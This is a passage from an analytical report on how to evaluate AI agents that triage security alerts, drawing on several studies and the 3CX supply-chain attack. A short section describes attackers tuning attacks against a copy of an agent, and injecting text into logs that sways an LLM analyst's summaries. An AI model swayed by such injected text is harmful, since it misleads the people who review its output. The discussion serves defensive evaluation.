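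*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) provides a real example. The researchers gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from the SOC's own records. In one, an internal machine had set off 15 alerts by probing ports across the network, as an intruder looking for a way in might do. The firm's asset database listed the machine as a vulnerability scanner, which the firm ran on a schedule. The researchers classed the case as trivial for someone with that context and as needing real analysis for someone without it. All 12 analysts judged it correctly, and eight could explain why, using the database.

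Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite years of promising research. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning does well. One difficulty they named is the "semantic gap", which lecture notes from UC Riverside explain as the question of how the features a detector measures relate to what activity means in a particular network. Language models narrow that gap in one respect, because they can read a maintenance log or a colleague's note if someone gives them access to it.

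### Local context in Elastic's own SOC

Elastic sells software for storing and searching security logs, and uses its own products in its SOC. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) reports that when the security team first used AI agents to assess alerts, the agents could see only the current alert and the logs. Their verdicts were right about 60% of the time, and the analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand.

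The team kept the same model and changed what the agents could read. The agents now receive the guide that Elastic's detection engineers write for investigating each rule's alerts. They also get data from the personnel system showing whether the user joined in the last 90 days, is about to leave, or works in a higher-risk group such as the help desk. They can read the past 30 days of closed cases from the same rule, including the analysts' reasons and where the AI was wrong. One agent looks for patterns in this material, another runs queries and reaches a verdict, and a third writes the summary. Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts rose to 92%.

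"Correct" here means that the verdict matched the reason the analyst chose when closing the case, so the figure is an agreement rate, like CrowdStrike's. Elastic measured it on its own product and does not give the number of alerts, the share that were attacks, or recall and specificity separately. It also did not compare the old and new agents on the same alerts, so a quieter month or a repaired detection rule could account for some of the rise. Elastic introduced the new context and the three-agent design together, and it gave analysts a button that closes a case and marks the AI as correct, which may have raised agreement by itself.

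Alert history can also increase an agent's agreement with analysts without improving its judgement. Musquez gives the example of an agent knowing that a rule has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. That knowledge does help, but closing every alert from the rule would also match the analysts 96% of the time.

Even so, a 32-point rise is large, and the explanation is plausible and fits what engineering teams told Chuvakin and Rochford about the value of internal documents. The improvement came from Elastic's own guides, personnel data and past decisions, so another firm could install the same software and start nearer to 60%, at least until its engineers had written their own guides. Even at Elastic, the software has no past cases to draw on when a rule is new.

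### How security classifiers aged

Conditions within an organisation also change over time, and researchers measured the effect of such change on malware classifiers well before anyone sold a security agent. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two published classifiers for Android apps, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 when the apps were split at random into training and test sets, which was the usual procedure at the time. The scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

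The random split inflates scores because malware comes in families of closely related programs, and the split puts some members of nearly every family in the training data. That includes families that nobody had seen in 2014, whereas a classifier in real use cannot train on malware that has not yet appeared.

Pendlebury and colleagues also describe a less obvious mistake, which is to take a dataset's harmless apps from one period and its malicious apps from another. A classifier can then do well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by which Android features they use. Even classifiers that are regularly retrained to counter ageing may not perform consistently over time, according to the extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024).

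One could reasonably object that these results may not apply to security agents, because the language model was not trained on one SOC's old alerts. It relies on general knowledge about attacks, which presumably goes out of date more slowly. The next study offers some support for this, but only for agents that have not been tuned to their environment.

### Earlier and later alerts in one SOC

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), by researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, compared agents on earlier and later alerts from the working security operations center (SOC) of one large company. The researchers chose four types of alert: phishing emails, suspicious processes on computers, attempts to steal login credentials, and signs of malware contacting its operators. For each type, they drew 100 alerts from an earlier period and 150 from a strictly later one. They used the analysts'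 decisions to close or escalate alerts as the reference labels.

The REFINE method improves an agent by rewriting its instructions without changing the underlying model. A language model first reads all 100 earlier alerts and drafts a set of instructions. The agent then works through small batches of those alerts, and the language model revises the instructions based on the agent's mistakes, starting with any missed attacks. REFINE keeps the most accurate version that caught every attack among the 100. If no version did, all alerts of that type go to people.

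The researchers compared this with an agent that had no tailored instructions and with two existing methods for improving instructions automatically. GEPA evolves a pool of competing versions of the instructions, and ACE adds rules to a list. Neither method rejects instructions just because they miss an attack. The table gives each agent's recall on the earlier and then the later alerts, averaged over three runs.

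| Type of alert (attacks among the 150 later alerts) | No tuning | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (66) | 99% → 98% | 87% → 85% | 93% → 84% | 100% → 100% |
| Host processes (60) | 81% → 77% | 80% → 49% | 99% → 58% | 100% → 81% |
| Credential theft (19) | 92% → 83% | 79% → 49% | 96% → 92% | 100% → 100% |
| Contact with operators (5) | 89% → 100% | 81% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

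On host-process alerts, ACE's recall fell from 99.2% on the earlier alerts to 58.0% on the later ones, and REFINE's fell from 100% to 80.7%. ACE therefore missed about 25 of the 60 later attacks, and REFINE missed about 12. A vendor that had tuned an agent with ACE could have accurately reported its recall on the earlier alerts, but the agent would still have missed about two in five of the later attacks on a customer.

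The untuned agent fell only from 81.3% to 77.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few attacks. This suggests that the later attacks were not much harder and that most of the tuned agents' decline came from tuning. Tuning can cause overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the examples instead of a pattern that carries over to new ones. ACE's rules for host-process alerts ran to about 42,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than five times the length of REFINE's instructions, and most of those rules presumably described the hundred old alerts very well.

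The study cannot fully separate overfitting from the effect of time. To do so, the researchers would have needed to keep some alerts from the earlier period out of the tuning. A drop in performance on those alerts would have been due to overfitting, and any further drop on the later alerts would have been due to the passage of time. The study also does not give the length of either period, so readers cannot tell from it how fast an agent declines.

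Perfect recall on the earlier alerts did little to ensure high recall on later ones. Chen and colleagues went back through the rule lists that ACE had produced and picked the most accurate of those with 100% recall on the earlier host-process alerts. These lists had 57.5% recall on the later alerts, no better than before. REFINE's greater caution evidently came from how it built its instructions, and not just from the final selection.

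REFINE's accuracy on host-process alerts rose from 76% to 78% between the two periods, while its recall fell by 19 points. Accuracy rose because REFINE correctly closed more of the harmless alerts, which outweighed the attacks it missed. Monitoring only for a drop in accuracy would not have detected the decline in recall.

The opposite happened with credential-theft alerts, where REFINE kept its 100% recall but its accuracy dropped from 91% to 54%. The counts imply that specificity fell from about 90% to 47%, so REFINE went from escalating one in ten harmless alerts to more than half. The researchers traced this to new security programs the company had installed and new applications its employees had started using. 88% of the later harmless alerts came from processes that did not appear among the earlier ones. REFINE correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar processes, but only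 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones.

A buyer comparing the two periods would have had trouble predicting this change, because the mix of alerts by detection rule had hardly changed. A single rule produced 95 of the 100 earlier alerts and 137 of the 150 later ones. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a way to divide a loss of performance into parts, and it counts poor results on rare or unseen inputs as a change in the mix. That is correct by definition, but reweighting the earlier alerts would not help here, because none of them came from the new processes. The agent failed in the safer direction, since the failure gave analysts more harmless alerts to read but did not cause any attack to go unread.

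The cases in which recall held also need careful interpretation. REFINE caught all 66 phishing attacks, which is good evidence of high recall. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, an agent with a true recall much below 96% would be unlikely to catch them all. But REFINE also escalated about two-thirds of the harmless phishing alerts. In the last row of the table, it was right about 98% of all alerts and caught every attack, but there were only five attacks. An agent with a true recall of 55% would catch all five about once in 20 tries (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The researchers repeated the test three times, but the sample is still only five attacks.

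Both sets also contained a higher proportion of attacks than the SOC's normal queue, because the researchers picked out the attacks available in each period. Precision calculated from these sets would therefore be far too high.

Labels can also become wrong over time. Chen and colleagues give the example of an indicator of attack, such as a known hostile address. Analysts escalate alerts about it until the company blocks the address at the edge of its network. After that, the same evidence can be safely closed. REFINE's designers therefore recommend rebuilding the instructions from recent alerts and discarding the old ones, since instructions that still satisfied every old example would preserve outdated decisions.

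### When the product changes after the test

Alerts change over time, and vendors also change the agent. The missing test date on CrowdStrike's figure matters because the agent may have changed since the test.

REFINE includes an experiment that shows what a change of model can do. Chen and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3.2, the model behind their agent, with Kimi-K2.6, from another developer, and repeated the tests on the 100 earlier alerts of each type. These are the results for the agent without tailored instructions:

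| Type of alert (attacks among the 100 alerts) | Accuracy, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Accuracy, Kimi-K2.6 | Recall, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Recall, Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (50) | 55% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| Host processes (40) | 66% | 79% | 81% | 90% |
| Credential theft (8) | 22% | 22% | 92% | 71% |
| Contact with operators (9) | 92% | 93% | 89% | 67% |

The new model's recall fell by about 20 points for two of the four types of alert, even though accuracy improved or stayed level for all four. A vendor looking only at accuracy could have announced the model as an upgrade. The sets for those two types contain only eight and nine attacks, so the size of the fall is very uncertain, but a buyer would want to know about it before the new model started closing alerts.

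A change of wording alone can alter an agent's performance. In one of REFINE's runs on credential-theft alerts, the model added a rule for recognising trusted software. Accuracy rose from 56% to 86%, but recall fell from 100% to 75% because the new rule led the agent to close two of the eight attacks. Later edits repaired this, and others made performance worse. The researchers found that recall changed in sudden jumps as the text changed, so a small edit could have a large effect.

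An agent's performance also depends on its tools and structure. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested three designs on the same set of alerts. The false-positive rate was 29.8% for a single model that saw only the alert, 24.9% for a single model that could also look things up, and 14.2% for CORTEX, a team of specialised agents with the same tools. Several of the researchers work for a security vendor, and CORTEX is their own design. If a customer's permissions block a tool that the agent had in the vendor's test, the customer gets something closer to the weaker design. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX can be sensitive to distribution shift and to tools that return incomplete information.

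Someone other than the vendor may decide when an agent changes. Elastic's agents, for example, use models run by other companies, which update and retire those models on their own schedules. Some agents' verdicts can also change without any new release. Elastic's agents read the last 30 days of closed cases before each verdict, so the same alert could get a different verdict in October than in August, even with the same model and instructions.

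Elastic Security Labs says that a team cannot tell from public leaderboards which model to trust in its SOC, and it built its own tests of models on security work. AiSOC, an open-source project, goes further by identifying the exact version of the code and test data behind each result it publishes, and it reruns its basic tests on every proposed change to the code. These tests never call a language model, and the project says its 97% score for recognising attack tactics "mostly checks that dataset and extractor agree with each other". It plans weekly runs of the live agent, but those results are blank on its page.

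When a vendor's figure names a version, like "release 4.2" in the invented claim about three hospitals, a buyer can at least ask whether the vendor has repeated the test since. To compare a new version with the old one, the vendor should run both on the same stored alerts, so that only the agent differs. But stored alerts go out of date, as the hundred credential-theft alerts did when the company installed new software. A new version could do better than the old one on stored alerts and still do badly on this month's, so the vendor or the buyer also has to test it on recent alerts with freshly checked labels.

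## Why rare and new attacks escape benchmark tests

Even a test on this month's alerts, with every label checked, will contain few examples of rare attacks and none that nobody has tried yet. Attacks have a long tail: many kinds are individually rare but together make up a material share of what occurs. In a hypothetical test with 200 attack-related alerts, phishing, password guessing and common malware account for 190, and the other ten are each a different kind, such as a tampered software update or an administrator copying the payroll. An agent that catches all 190 and misses all ten has a recall of 95%, although it recognised only three of the 13 kinds.

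The agent scores much worse when its errors are weighted by damage. If each rare attack does 100 times the damage of a common one, the agent prevented 190 units of damage out of 1,190, or 16%. Rare attacks don't always do more damage, but an intruder who makes the effort to tamper with a software update is presumably seeking access to more than one mailbox.

Published tests can also contain very few examples of some attacks. In the benchmark behind *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts come from scans of a web server, so an agent could miss the other five and still have a recall of almost 98%. It is especially hard to collect examples of attacks by advanced persistent threats, the skilled and often state-backed groups that hide in a network for months. *APT-MCL* (2026) notes that even the best-known simulated dataset, from a programme run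 by the American defence research agency DARPA, contains only a few such attacks. One set of scores in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) is based on three attacks.

### Estimating what a test left out

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a version of this problem at Bletchley Park, while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate needs only two counts. If n is the number of cases seen so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then:

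chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

If 60 kinds of alert appear exactly once in a test of 2,000 alerts, an estimated 60 / 2,000 = 3% of future alerts will be of kinds missing from the test. A SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day would then see about 300 such alerts daily. For the 200 attacks above, the estimate is 10 / 200, so about one future attack in 20 would be of a kind missing from the test.

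This works because we can treat each of the 2,000 alerts as if it were the next to arrive. Its kind is missing from the other 1,999 only if it was the sole example, which is true of 60 alerts. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all alerts, a test of n alerts misses it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected share of future alerts from missed kinds is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected value of N₁ / n is almost the same, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and calculating N₁ / n doesn't require knowing the shares or how many kinds exist.

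The estimate depends on how alerts are grouped into kinds. Grouping REFINE's credential-theft alerts by detection rule would suggest that the earlier alerts covered almost everything, even though most of the later harmless ones came from new programs. The test cases also have to be a random sample of the alert queue. The six alerts in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, each of a different kind, give an estimate of 100%, which is meaningless because the researchers wrote the alerts rather than sampling them from a queue.

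More seriously, the estimate assumes that future cases are independent draws from the same mixture as past ones. Harmless alerts may roughly fit this assumption between software rollouts, but attacks don't, because people choose them. The overall miss rate depends on how common each kind of attack is, and a test fixes those shares at their past values. An attacker who discovers which kind the agent misses can use only that kind. In the 200-attack example, that would raise the miss rate from 5% to 100% without any change in the agent.

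### How many attacks of each kind a test needs

If an agent catches every attack of one kind in a test, the result puts an upper limit on its miss rate for that kind. The surgeons' rule of three applies here too, so after n independent attacks with no misses, the limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

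By the exact limit, to support a claim that the agent misses under 5% of attacks, a test needs 59 attacks with no misses, or 93 with one miss. The claim applies only to the kind of attack tested, since 59 phishing emails are no evidence about tampered software updates. Covering all 13 kinds in the example would take 767 attacks if the agent missed none.

Examples of rare attacks take a long time to collect. In the imaginary SOC with ten attack-related alerts a day, a kind that makes up one attack in 200 appears about once every 20 days.

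| Miss rate to rule out | Attacks to catch in a row | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 9 months |
| 10% | 29 | 19 months |
| 5% | 59 | 3 years |
| 1% | 299 | 16 years |

By the time the SOC had collected its 59 examples, both the agent and the attackers' methods would have changed. Seeding attacks provides examples faster, but they must still be independent. Fifty-nine copies of one phishing email amount to roughly one test, as do 59 alerts from one intrusion.

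### The 3CX attack of 2023

3CX makes business phone systems, including a desktop app for making calls. It has more than 600,000 customers, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. In March 2023, some customers received an update that contained malware.

The attackers had entered 3CX through another company's software. Mandiant, the security firm 3CX hired to investigate, attributes the attack to a group with North Korean links. In 2022, a 3CX employee installed a trading program called X_TRADER on a personal computer. The installer came from the program maker's website and carried a valid digital signature, but it contained malware, according to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*. The attackers stole the employee's work credentials and eventually took control of the systems 3CX uses to build its Windows and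 Mac apps. Customers therefore got malware from their usual supplier, inside a signed app that many had used for years.

Some security products detected it anyway. SentinelOne (2023) reports a spike in detections of the app's behaviour from 22 March, and its software quarantined the installers by default. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was getting these alerts. The post mentioned shellcode (small pieces of machine code that attackers often use) and code injected into another program's memory. Other customers were getting the alerts too, and Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* describes how they wrote exceptions for the app, assuming that signed software from the manufacturer was safe. An exception stops a security product from raising alerts about a program, including future ones. Fortinet reports that many organisations wrote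 exceptions for the app.

A member of 3CX's support staff joined the discussion on 28 March and advised customers to contact SentinelOne. The chief executive, Nick Galea, later told The Register that 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and that VirusTotal had cleared it (Vumetric, *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*, 2023). The company therefore took the SentinelOne alert for a false positive, which he said was "not unusual for VoIP apps" (apps that make calls over the internet). A second check a few days later gave the same result.

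On 29 March, CrowdStrike (2023) reported malicious activity from what it called "a legitimate, signed binary". The 3CX app was contacting servers that the attackers controlled and installing more malware, and in a few cases the attackers were working on the machines by hand. Some customers may have seen nothing suspicious until then because, as Huntress found, the malicious code waited seven days before contacting its servers. An analyst who checked the app's network traffic on 23 March might have found nothing wrong. 3CX wrote in its first notice that the attackers had picked which machines would receive the later stages, and that most machines never received them. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* records that the attackers went on to target defence and cryptocurrency firms.

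Anyone triaging the alert in that first week had a lot of evidence for closing it. The supplier was well known, the signature was valid, VirusTotal had found nothing, and other customers were calling it a false alarm. If the app had also triggered 500 earlier alerts, all harmless, then by the rule of three the chance that the next one was an attack would be at most about 0.6%. An agent that closed every alert would have been right 500 times in a row, and an analyst who investigated each one would have wasted weeks.

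But the 500 alerts all concerned earlier versions of the app. Version 18.12.407, one of those that contained the malware, had no record of harmless alerts. The rule of three assumes that the next alert comes from the same source as the previous ones, which was no longer true once the attackers had changed the app.

The mistake would barely lower an accuracy figure, since 500 correct verdicts out of 501 is 99.8%. But if 1,000 of 3CX's customers used the same agent, and it gave the app's record the same weight everywhere, it could wrongly close the alert at all 1,000 in the same week. An average over customers and months would not show this, because it is the same whether the errors are scattered or happen together.

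Treating every new version of an app as unknown can also cause problems. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) claims that the company's machine-learning detector blocked the update days before the attack became public. One customer complained that the block had shut down its call centre for a day. The company's researchers needed almost a day to work out what the detector had found, and some customers overrode it. This is a vendor's account of its own success, published nearly three years later, but it resembles SentinelOne's. In both accounts, software detected an attack that nobody had yet described, and people then had to decide whether to trust the detection. Vendors now sell agents to make that decision. Vuksan's *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (2026) uses the 3CX case to argue that those agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts.

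Some of the best evidence for escalating was outside any one customer's logs. *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023), an advisory from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the first detections by antivirus vendors to 22 March, and Fortinet also reports that several products began flagging the app that day. An agent with access to other vendors' detections would have had a reason to doubt the app's good record. 3CX later admitted its handling of alerts "needed significant improvement" and opened a forum where its staff mark each reported alert as under review, false positive or confirmed.

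### Attackers who respond to the agent

The 3CX attackers had to get past security products in general. Once many organisations use the same agent, an attacker has a reason to prepare for it specifically, for instance by obtaining a copy and testing the attack against it until it closes the alert. Some malware evades an older defence in a similar way, by doing very little in a sandbox, and this misled the classifiers in Kaya and colleagues' study. A benchmark made from attacks recorded before the agent existed cannot include this kind of preparation, so its recall figure covers only attackers who made no effort to avoid the agent. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* acknowledges that its dataset has no attacks designed to evade language models.

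Attackers can also manipulate language models in a way that they could not manipulate older detectors. Logs contain text that outsiders wrote, and the agent reads it while investigating. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) reports that such text can influence a language model doing an analyst's work, and that it affects summaries more than verdicts. This is a problem for a SOC that relies on people to review the agent's decisions, because they may read only the summary.

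Because attackers adapt, useful results are also harder to publish. A table of recall for each kind of attack would help a buyer far more than one overall figure, but it would also show attackers which kinds the agent often misses. A vendor could reasonably share such a table only in confidence, which is still better than sharing nothing if the buyer can check it.

### Whether language models cope better with new attacks

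Vendors can reasonably answer some of these concerns by pointing out that language models are trained on descriptions of a wide variety of attacks and may be able to reason about one that is new to them. Earlier machine-learning detectors learned from labelled examples of particular attacks.

Earlier detectors did much worse on families of attacks that were missing from their training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four of them on recorded network traffic, leaving out one family at a time, and then tested them on the missing family. The detection threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of harmless traffic. All four detected at least 99.9% of attacks from families in the training data, but their average detection rates on the missing families were 76.2%, 40.2%, 25.8% and 22.8%.

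Zaro originally planned to test detectors on altered copies of known attacks in place of new ones. Even with the strongest realistic alterations, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the copies, so that test would have hidden their weakness against new attacks. A vendor that tests its agent on variations of familiar attacks could be misled in the same way.

Several studies suggest that language models do better at detecting new attacks. In *GenTI* (2026), a language model writes the rules that a detector uses. With added training and feedback, detection of unseen attacks rose from roughly 45% to 87.4%, while false positives fell from about 8.5% to 2.3%. That is a large gain, but the 45% comes from an early version of the same system, not an older kind of detector.

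*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) does make that comparison. Its system, ANCHOR, gives a language model information about what is normal in the organisation. On six DARPA datasets, it recovered more traces of the attacks than earlier systems and was better at identifying the stages of each attack. But these datasets come from the programme that *APT-MCL* describes as short of advanced attacks, so they may represent only a few kinds of attack.

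Results from one network may not carry over to another. In *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models*, Ali, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a detector on a small language model and gave it 100 labelled examples of each known class of traffic. It had a higher F1 score for unknown attacks than five other methods on both of their datasets. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it worked well in one direction and poorly in the reverse. They also cite two agents built on larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which caught 61% and 65% of unknown attacks. Newer models have replaced both, but a better model might not have helped much, because the GPT-4o agent relied on conventional classifiers that labelled unknown traffic as harmless with high confidence.

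Tests of longer investigations are less encouraging. For *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 370 cases from reconstructions of 56 advanced attacks, varying which logs were available. Eleven language models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could have revealed, and the records they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. This task is harder than triage, where one piece of evidence can be enough to escalate an alert, so 44.3% is not an estimate of triage recall, but the models still overlooked much of the attack activity recorded in the logs.

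It is also hard to tell whether an attack is new to a language model. Zaro could leave a family of attacks out of the training data, but a buyer cannot remove 3CX from a model that was trained on dozens of articles about it. An agent that escalates a replay of the 3CX attack may do so only because it recognises the name. Attacks that became public after the model's training data ends make a fairer test, but few exist at any time, and the rule of three applies to them too.

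On this evidence, agents built on language models probably miss fewer new attacks than the detectors in Zaro's tests, though nobody can say how many fewer for a given product. The 3CX case also required the ability to weigh conflicting evidence. Security products had already recognised the app's behaviour as dangerous, but an agent would have had to weigh that finding against a valid signature, a clean scan and a long harmless record. Local context seems to have made Elastic's agents much better at matching their analysts, but in the last week of March 2023 it could have led an agent to close the 3CX alert.

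## What the record of an investigation shows that the verdict does not

Suppose two agents had closed the 3CX alert as harmless, one after checking the app's signature, its VirusTotal result and its network traffic, and the other after a single search that returned nothing. A test that scores only verdicts would mark both wrong, and would have marked both right if the alert had been harmless. To tell the agents apart, someone has to read each one's trace, which is the recorded sequence of its queries, results and decisions on an alert.

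*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares 6,235 traces from five kinds of agent. The researchers, at Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, for this comparison, then designed an agent, AIDA, to avoid the faults they found.

### Investigating alerts in replayed logs

ALERT-BENCH replays recorded logs, in their original order, through Wazuh, a free security product that collects logs, applies detection rules and raises alerts. The agent receives one alert and nothing else. It has to decide what to look up, using four kinds of search and a list of machines, before it closes the alert or escalates it. (SIABench supplied the relevant traffic.)

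The logs come from a testbed that *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes as a model of a small company's network, with 9 to 27 Linux computers and simulated employees who follow fixed rules for switching between activities. According to *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026), the attack steps enter the logs at known times. This makes the labels more dependable than most, although simulated employees probably do fewer odd things than real ones.

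The main test covers four days and 1,247 alerts, of which 225 are attack-related. All five agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 now several generations old, and had the same search tools. They differed only in how they organised the work.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts closed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search, up to five, after reading the last result | 116 (52%) |
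| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70%) |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other figures in the paper.)

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks, at 40.4%, and cost the least. CoVe used more than six times as many tokens per alert and missed the most. The five agents often missed different attacks. All five escalated 32 of the attacks, at least one escalated 199, and none escalated the other 26. A SOC that ran all five and escalated whenever any of them did would catch 88% of the attacks, but it would also make 143 needless escalations. The same model with the same tools could evidently have found the evidence for most of the missed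 attacks.

### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

The traces point to empty searches as one large cause of agents closing attack-related alerts. ReAct closed 69 of 70 such alerts (98.6%) when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%. The other three approaches each closed at least 88% of attack alerts when they had found nothing.

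An empty result does tell an investigator something, but often very little. How much it tells depends on how often the same search would come back empty in an attack:

odds of an attack after an empty search = odds before × P(empty | attack) / P(empty | harmless)

If a search comes back empty for 90% of harmless alerts and 80% of attacks, an empty result lowers the chance that an alert is an attack only slightly, for example from 18% to 16%. If the search contains a typo, or the log it queries stopped recording last week, it comes back empty every time, and the chance stays at 18%.

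The benchmark's totals suggest that finding no records was almost useless as a reason to close an alert. Across the five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after retrieving no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attack-related. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts in the test, so an agent that closed alerts at random would have been wrong about as often. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because it counts the other 937 closures as correct.

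The traces are not enough to prove that empty results caused the closures, since alerts that leave little in the logs may simply be harder. But the searches themselves seem to have mattered. On the 120 attack alerts for which both systems retrieved something, they escalated nearly the same number, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often retrieved nothing. Searching again after an empty result did not help it either. It escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two had.

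### Self-review and the effort before closing

Two of the approaches include a review of the verdict, and in both the review reduced accuracy. Self-Refine's review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. CoVe's review corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 right ones wrong.

The two methods erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine's review mostly changed closures to escalations, and its needless escalations rose from 8 to 65. CoVe's review reversed correct escalations, and the number of attacks it escalated fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent reached a different conclusion without retrieving any new records. A vendor's assurance that its agent double-checks every verdict is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the check consists of.

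The five approaches made about the same number of searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, but for four of them, fewer searches returned records before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. An agent arguably has more reason to search thoroughly before closing an alert, since a closed alert may never get a second look.

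### How AIDA reaches a verdict

AIDA divides the work among three language-model roles and one piece of ordinary software.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and asks for searches, up to five in a round. The Executor, which contains no language model, runs them and writes each result to a shared record called the Investigation Ledger. It marks whether a search returned records, ran and found nothing, or failed. The roles can add entries to the ledger but cannot overwrite them.
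2. The Strategist commits itself to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it. If it has used up its searches, it must commit with what it has.
3. The Adversary receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the facts in the argument appear in the ledger. It can then object that some of the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a particular piece of evidence is missing.
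4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It either decides or names what is still missing and sends the Strategist back for another round, up to three in all.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate a case. To close one, it needs either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. An empty search is not enough on its own.

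In one published trace, a user named Rebecca Blake logs in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposes to escalate, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins are too close together for a person and look scripted. The Adversary objects that every login succeeded and came from one internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closes the alert.

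On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It searched more before closing an alert (4.8 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.3). For every attack alert, at least one search returned records before AIDA reached a verdict. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, against less than 2 cents for Direct-Prompt. The imaginary SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay nearly $1,100 a day for AIDA.

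### How far the AIDA result carries

The fall in missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance. But the researchers based AIDA's design on lessons from the same 1,247 alerts they then tested it on. They did tune the agents' instructions on 170 other alerts, and stopped changing them before the evaluation. But those alerts came from the same four days in the same simulated company, so AIDA's designers knew what kind of attack it would face.

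The attacks were also mostly scans of a web server: 126 alerts came from someone guessing at the names of folders and 94 from a search for weaknesses in WordPress, the web publishing software. AIDA caught 217 of those 220. The other five alerts were three from a scan for running services and two from an intruder gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them: all three service scans and one of the two about administrator rights. The researchers rightly decline to conclude anything from five alerts. A buyer should decline as well to read 3.1% as a miss rate for intruders who are already inside. (In fairness to AIDA, three of its seven misses had a log line identical to a harmless one apart from the time and process number.)

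A good score on this test may not have required a good investigation. In the paper's breakdown by detection rule, two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all the others, without investigating any, would have 97.8% recall and 100% precision, compared with AIDA's 96.9% and 94.8%. Nobody could write that program without first seeing some labels, and the five studied agents did badly on the same alerts, so the test was not easy for them.

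*HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) sets three conditions for a test of investigation: the alert must not give away the answer, searches must differ in the resources they use and in how much they reveal, and the labels must record what really happened. None of the three public datasets it examined met all three conditions. In one, a simple rule applied to the alert's text classified 44 of 46 alerts correctly. In another, which holds incidents from 5,340 organisations, knowing which organisation an incident came from removed about two-thirds of the uncertainty about its label, because several large organisations gave all their incidents the same label. All three datasets lacked both attacks that look like routine administration and routine administration that looks like an attack.

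AIDA's own trace data also help to show which part of the design did the work. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times. It was right every time, and every time it turned a needless escalation into a closure. It never rescued an attack that the Strategist had proposed to close, and with GPT-4.1 it never asked for a second round. The Strategist's first verdicts therefore already had the full 96.9% recall. A smaller experiment on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related, fits this:

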